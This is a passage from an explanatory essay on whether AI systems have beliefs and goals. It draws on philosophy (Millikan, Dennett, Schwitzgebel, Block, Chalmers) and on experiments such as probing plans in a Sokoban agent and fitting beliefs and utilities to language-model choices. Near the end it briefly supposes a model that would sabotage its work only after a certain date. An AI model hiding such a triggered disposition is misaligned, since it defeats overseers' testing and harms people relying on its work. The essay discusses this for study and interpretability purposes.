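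These experiments concern present use. The case for selected use is indirect, but stronger than it would be for a coin-tracking state in the coin agent. During training, the cheese moved within the top-right region, so an agent that tracked it could go straight to it instead of searching. The network applies the same weights at every position in the image, so a cheese detector that training shaped in the top right also works elsewhere. On Millikan's theory, a mark in the bottom left can then get its function from the mechanism that made it, as a chameleon's new skin pattern does.

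### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. It can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent with no built-in model of the game or planning procedure. Its network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

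The researchers trained linear probes to predict two things about each square from the activations: the direction, if any, from which the agent would next enter it, and the direction, if any, in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes that led boxes to targets. In some levels, the agent appeared to consider a short route, find that it was blocked and replace it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate.

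To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tried this on 200 levels in which the agent had to walk by the longer route, and on 200 in which it had to push a box that way, and repeated it with random vectors of similar size:

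| Layer | Agent's route, probe's vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe's vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random vectors varied widely, with standard deviations as high as 38 percentage points, so the evidence is weakest for boxes in the first layer. Elsewhere, the evidence of present use is strong. The agent followed a different route to the end, rather than making just one odd move, and in the published examples the decoded plan changed to match.

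An arrow in such a plan predicts what the agent will do and also helps to make it happen, as intentions do on Millikan's account. Like an intention, an arrow seems to describe and direct the same thing, whereas the hen's call describes one thing and directs another.

Each arrow is a very limited goal, such as pushing a particular box to the left. It serves the further goal of solving the level. Bush and colleagues did not look for a separate state that specifies this further goal. Their interventions changed how the agent pursued it but not the goal itself, since the agent still put all the boxes on the targets. The further goal may exist only in how the network assesses and revises its plans.

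There is also some evidence of selected use. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The better their probes could read the plans in a copy, the more extra levels that copy solved when it had time to think. We would expect this if training kept the plans because they helped the agent choose its moves. A more direct test would disrupt the plans in each copy and measure how much reward the agent lost.

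### Goals in language models

Butlin argues that a language model trained only to predict text is not an agent, because its outputs never affected its later inputs during training. Such a model can write a general's plan of attack, but the state that keeps the plan consistent describes what a general would want. Butlin would deny that the model was an agent even if it learned to copy an agent's choices perfectly. This conclusion is hard to use in safety work, because a perfect copy of a dangerous agent would be just as dangerous.

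Training that scores whole conversations or completed tasks can meet Butlin's condition. He imagines a chatbot that predicts how a user would respond to each message it might send. If it could also evaluate the resulting conversations and choose its message accordingly, it would be acting for instrumental reasons. Its predictions would play the role of beliefs, and we would look for its goals in its evaluations.

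In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. A small change to a prompt can greatly change a model's behavior, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent, one that wants to win at chess, another that wants to write a poem. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might underlie all of the model's behavior.

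Consumer semantics can accommodate part of each reply. Fine-tuning may have given the network a mechanism whose function is to produce a directive state for whatever task the prompt sets. "Win this game" would then be a real but temporary goal whose function derives from that mechanism. Pleasing the user might be what the mechanism is for, even if no state represents it as a goal, just as a heart is for circulating blood but doesn't represent circulation.

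Okcu and colleagues' key-and-door agent relied heavily on its written reasoning, which suggests that researchers shouldn't look for such temporary goals only in activations. A sentence such as "Next, I should get the key" can guide everything the model writes afterward. If training rewards completed tasks, it can also favour such sentences because they have this effect. The sentence would then be a directive representation by selected use as well as present use. One test would be to change "key" to "door" in the sentence and see whether the agent takes a sensible route to the door from several positions.

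Training a model to have a known aim may not make a goal easier to find inside it. Cywiński and colleagues, for example, trained models to give hints about a word without ever writing it. Their techniques searched for the concealed word, not for a state that directs the models to conceal it. The models might have no such state and instead have two habits, giving hints and avoiding the word.

Developers can also know how they trained a model without knowing its aim. Suppose they train a travel assistant to recommend a certain hotel chain, and in every training example that chain is also the cheapest. They would say its aim is to promote the chain, but it may have learned to find the cheapest room. To tell which, they would have to separate the two, as Langosco and colleagues did, in this case by offering cheaper rooms elsewhere.

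If the assistant still recommended the chain, the developers could look for a state that specifies the chain and replace it with the state produced by a prompt that openly asks the assistant to promote a rival. If the original state represents a goal, the replacement should affect hotel recommendations, travel plans and price comparisons in ways that suit each task, including tasks not included in the training. If the assistant has only learned separate habits, the developers would have to find and change each one individually.

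## Can a model have beliefs or goals without a matching internal state?

One travel assistant could recommend a hotel chain because of a dozen separate habits, and another could recommend it just as reliably because of a single internal state that specifies the chain. Under consumer semantics, only the second would have a represented goal. Some philosophers and decision theorists instead think that what a system does, or would do, determines what it believes and wants, and that its internal machinery matters because it produces that behavior.

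### Belief as a pattern that predicts

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) starts from a method of prediction he calls the intentional strategy. We treat a system as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose. We then predict that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes. If this strategy reliably predicts a wide range of the system's behavior, Dennett counts the system as a believer. On his account, it believes a particular claim if the interpretation that best predicts its behavior includes that belief.

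Dennett's best argument is that the intentional strategy finds something real. He imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle in a stockbroker's body, and so predict exactly how the broker's fingers will move as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. Countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Martians who saw only particles would miss this pattern, because noticing it requires treating the broker as someone who wants shares.

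Dennett answers the objection that the strategy works on anything, even a lectern. We could say that a lectern stays where it is because it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to remain there, but this gives us no prediction we didn't already have. A thermostat does slightly better, but its states mean very little, since someone could connect the same mechanism to a water tank and "too cold" would become "too empty". As we add eyes, some knowledge of geography and the ability to shop for fuel, its internal organization suits fewer and fewer other jobs, and it becomes natural to say that it has beliefs about heat.

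Dennett therefore accepts that a versatile believer needs a complex interior, and even that its organization contains or implies a representation of its surroundings. Unlike Millikan, he holds that the system is a believer because of its predictable behavior, which the complex interior is needed to produce. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) applies his undemanding sense of "belief" to language models and tests, for example, whether their answers respect what follows logically from their other answers.

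### Belief as a set of dispositions

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. An extravert is someone who tends to act, feel and think in certain ways, whatever in the brain produces those tendencies. For him, believing that plaid dungarees are hideous likewise means being disposed to say so, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them and to think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair.

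He argues that this is what people care about when they ask what someone believes. Suppose a friend has all the usual dispositions but a very different internal architecture, and we decide that she doesn't "believe" things but "schmelieves" them. We would soon want a word for what belief and schmelief have in common, and that word would be more useful than either. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel adds that anyone who identifies beliefs with inner representations has to specify which representations cause the behavior. A person who never visits a shop on Mondays might have stored "closed on Mondays", "open Tuesday to Sunday" or a memory of a locked door. It seems arbitrary to make whether she believes the shop is closed on Mondays depend on which of these she stored.

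The account also allows for people who have some of the dispositions and lack others, such as someone who sincerely calls a bridge safe but always takes a longer route to avoid it. Schwitzgebel calls these "in-between" cases in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill, 2023) argues against his revival of dispositionalism, including his claim that it handles such cases better than representationalism does.

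Schwitzgebel's dispositions include conscious experiences, so a system without consciousness could at best be an in-between believer. For machines he defines "belief*", which drops this requirement. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently gives that answer, uses the fact when it is relevant to other questions, rarely contradicts it, and keeps to it unless given contrary evidence. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron and then, in the same reply, cobalt. He denied that models of that time had beliefs* about the periodic table, though they did better on common knowledge. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly defends ascribing beliefs and desires to language models on ordinary grounds, while urging more caution about consciousness.

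### Beliefs and values read off choices

Decision theory specifies how beliefs, values and choices should fit together. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, the agent chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility. We can assign a probability to each event and a number, called a utility, to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The probabilities serve as the agent's beliefs and the utilities as its preferences.

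Suppose a bet gains r points if an event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't. If p is the event's probability, the bet is worth taking when

pr > 1 − p, or p > 1/(r + 1)

An agent that accepts the bet when r is 4 but declines it when r is 2 acts as if it thinks the event has a probability between 20% and 33%. We can work this out without looking inside the agent.

The best argument for this approach is that it tells us what would count against ascribing a belief. In an introductory post on the psychology of language models, the computer scientist Bryan Wilder points out that any behavior fits some bizarre enough mixture of beliefs and desires, and concludes that ascribing beliefs is informative only relative to a standard of rationality. People don't fully meet such standards either. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026) presents an imagined exchange in which a speaker tells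 a sceptical audience that the beliefs researchers obtain from people also depend on how they ask.

Choices don't always separate beliefs from values. Someone who is indifferent between winning $1 if it rains and winning $1 if it stays dry may think rain has a probability of 1/2 and value money equally in either case. Or they may give rain a probability of 1/3 and value money twice as much when it rains, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. Savage's conditions exclude the second explanation by requiring, in effect, that an outcome is worth the same whichever event occurs.

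An interpreter could also look inside the agent for the answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) contrasts two 1970s programmes for working out a person's beliefs and desires. Donald Davidson's interpreter could use only behavior, whereas David Lewis's could use every physical fact about the person. Researchers who interpreted a model in Lewis's way could examine its activations.

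### Block's look-up table

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that behaves sensibly but seems to have no mind. Its programmers store every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one participant's replies are sensible. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next reply from it. It could discuss Paris for an hour without working out any of its replies.

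Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, but he doesn't require that processing to resemble ours. If we met Martians who behaved like us but processed information quite differently, he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. He objects to the particular way this machine produces its replies.

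Block's argument is about intelligence, but it also applies to belief. The table has no state for "Paris is in France" that helps to produce answers about trains, museums and the euro. Programmers chose each reply separately. On Millikan's theory, each entry may therefore have the function of continuing one conversation, but nothing in the machine has the function of tracking where Paris is.

One reply is that no such machine could exist. If the judge chose from only 1,000 possible remarks at each of 30 turns, the table would need 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ paths, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Any real system that converses this well must reuse what it has stored, so its behavior is strong evidence about what is inside it. This fits Dennett's point about the thermostat.

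This reply supports inferring beliefs from behavior, but accepting it means accepting much of Block's point. If we trust the behavior because only a suitable internal structure could produce it, that structure seems to be part of what we were looking for. A committed interpretationist can still say that the table would have beliefs if it existed. Many people find that hard to accept, though intuitions about a machine larger than the universe deserve little weight.

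Although a complete table of answers is impossible, a model could still have a partial one and answer a few hundred test questions from memory. A test therefore needs unfamiliar questions before its results are much evidence of what the model would do elsewhere.

### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single number could predict a model's answers to many questions. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two versions of a social-science experiment would produce the higher average result.

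Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked in different ways how probable the event was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The researchers assumed that a hidden number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision a, they used

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β logit(z)

Here logit(z) is ln(z/(1 − z)), and β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. If α is 1.4 and β is 2, a model recommends screening about 20% of the time when its belief is 0.2, about half the time when it is 0.33, and about 80% of the time when it is 0.5.

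They then inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, and also did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

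The researchers also checked whether equivalent instructions produced the same decisions. A threshold of 33.3%, a bet that gains 2 points or loses 1, and a rule that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one should all lead to the same choice. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would act if the prompt described the action as a bet, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. Equations fitted on two areas and two of these framings still accurately predicted the best models' decisions in the remaining area and framing.

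This is good evidence for Dennett's kind of belief but weaker evidence for a persisting inner state. Every prompt contained the full case and asked the model to reason before answering, so it could have estimated the patient's risk afresh all 16 times. A medical risk calculator that could print a probability, a recommendation or a bet would also pass the kidney test. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief needs a particular kind of internal state.

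Another of Smolin and Wilder's experiments suggests that the belief is partly specific to a conversation. They had two models write several pieces of reasoning about the same case and answer several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before the answer. They acknowledge that they studied only single decisions, not long tasks.

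### Fitting goals to behavior

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied a similar method to values. They asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome, with mean μ and variance σ²:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a choice is close to 50/50 when the utilities are close. Larger models' choices fitted such utilities better and contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the most widely discussed result, GPT-4o's choices implied an exchange rate of about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

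Such a rate can exaggerate a slight preference. Suppose utility rises with the number of lives N as 0.1 ln N, because the numbers barely affect the model's choices. A tenfold increase then adds only 0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 0.23. A preference of the same size for one country becomes an exchange rate of ten to one, even though, if both variances are 0.5, the model would choose that country only 59% of the time when the numbers are equal. Forcing a choice also hides indifference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that models' apparent cultural preferences changed substantially with the format of the question. And a choice between two sentences about distant events may not predict what a model would do as an agent. The consistency of the choices still needs explaining, but it doesn't show that the model has a goal of saving some people before others.

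MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, work from actions instead. Their measure is how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal, perhaps imperfectly, than by guessing. Suppose cheese appears on the left or right at random and a mouse goes to it 80% of the time. Assuming that the mouse wants cheese improves the prediction by

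1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits

A mouse that always goes right scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese and 1 bit for the goal of going right. If the cheese is always on the right, it scores 1 bit for both. The measure then can't distinguish the two goals, just as the CoinRun agent's training couldn't.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. If someone swapped the effects of moving left and right, a mouse that wanted cheese would learn to move the other way. The adaptation can also happen through retraining, and then the evidence is about the process that produced the policy as well as the finished policy. This makes the definition closer to Millikan's concern with history than the other behavioral approaches are.

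### Where the approaches part

A delivery assistant might act in every respect as though a bridge is closed. It plans routes around the bridge, predicts later arrivals and answers "closed" when asked. Training gave it a separate habit for each task, and no single internal state guides them all. On Dennett's account, the assistant believes the bridge is closed, because attributing that belief to it is the simplest way to predict its behavior. On consumer semantics, it has several states that each direct one response, but no shared state that represents the bridge as closed.

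The difference shows when someone tells the assistant that the bridge has reopened. An assistant with a shared state could update everything at once, while this one might answer "open" and keep planning the detour. A dispositionalist can fairly reply that it therefore never had the full pattern of dispositions, but only after seeing the behavior we wanted to predict. Tracing what guides each answer could have let us predict this inconsistency beforehand.

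A translation model could track whether a document is forged and use this state to draft a warning. If later training added a step that deletes every warning, the model's output for every possible input would be the same as that of a model that can't detect forgeries. Dennett would have no reason to ascribe a belief about forgery to the model, and it would have no belief* about forgery either. On Millikan's theory, the state would still represent the forgery, because the mechanism that drafts warnings succeeds as designed only if the document really is forged.

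This state doesn't help predict the model's translations. It matters if a developer removes the deleting step or retrains the model, which might then start to warn people without having to learn how. By contrast, a model that would sabotage its work only after a certain date already has that disposition, so behavioral accounts can count the disposition even though no test before that date triggers it.

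*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines both internal representations and dispositions to act. If belief requires both, neither the delivery assistant nor the translation model fully meets the requirements.

In situations like those already tested, past behavior is usually the better guide to what a system will do. It is easier to observe than internal states, and Smolin and Wilder's predictions carried over to new framings and subjects. What the system uses internally matters more when explanations that fit its past behavior lead to different predictions in a new situation. For example, the transformer that predicted orbits accurately had learned a nonsensical law of gravity, so its good performance on one task was misleading about another. Internal evidence is the better guide only if researchers have found the right state and the mechanisms that use it, so a doubtful probe result shouldn't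 override a long record of consistent behavior.

### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes the systems people converse with as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behavior can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists offer this condition as a theory of belief, while Chalmers uses it only to define quasi-belief. A programmer can therefore ask whether a model quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux, and predict which libraries it will use, without first settling what belief is or whether the model has a mind.

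Calling a state a "quasi-belief" leaves open whether it is a genuine belief and whether the system is conscious. Chalmers accepts that simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain shape.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires are too easy to attribute, since even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could count as quasi-desiring to know more about the person typing. He adds that a prompt asking a model to play a villain can reverse its quasi-beliefs at once, which limits their use. Chalmers responds to worries about instability by arguing that interpretation needs only a core of consistent behavior, which he says current models have. Smolin and Wilder's results support him for the strongest models, at least on the decisions they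 tested. But Congdon is right that a quasi-belief is useful only if we know how widely it holds.

The term "quasi-belief" therefore leaves most of the practical questions unanswered. We still have to find out which prompts change a quasi-belief, whether it guides actions as well as answers, and whether it belongs to the model or to one conversation. Chalmers prefers to assign it to the conversation, which he treats as a thread of processing linked by the record of what came before. We also still need internal evidence. In his work on interpretability, Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a continuous record of a system's most important attitudes, worked out from its algorithm, internal states and surroundings. He warns that if we found the concepts *kill* and *humans* active in a system, we still wouldn't know whether it represented "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", or whether it held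 either as a goal.
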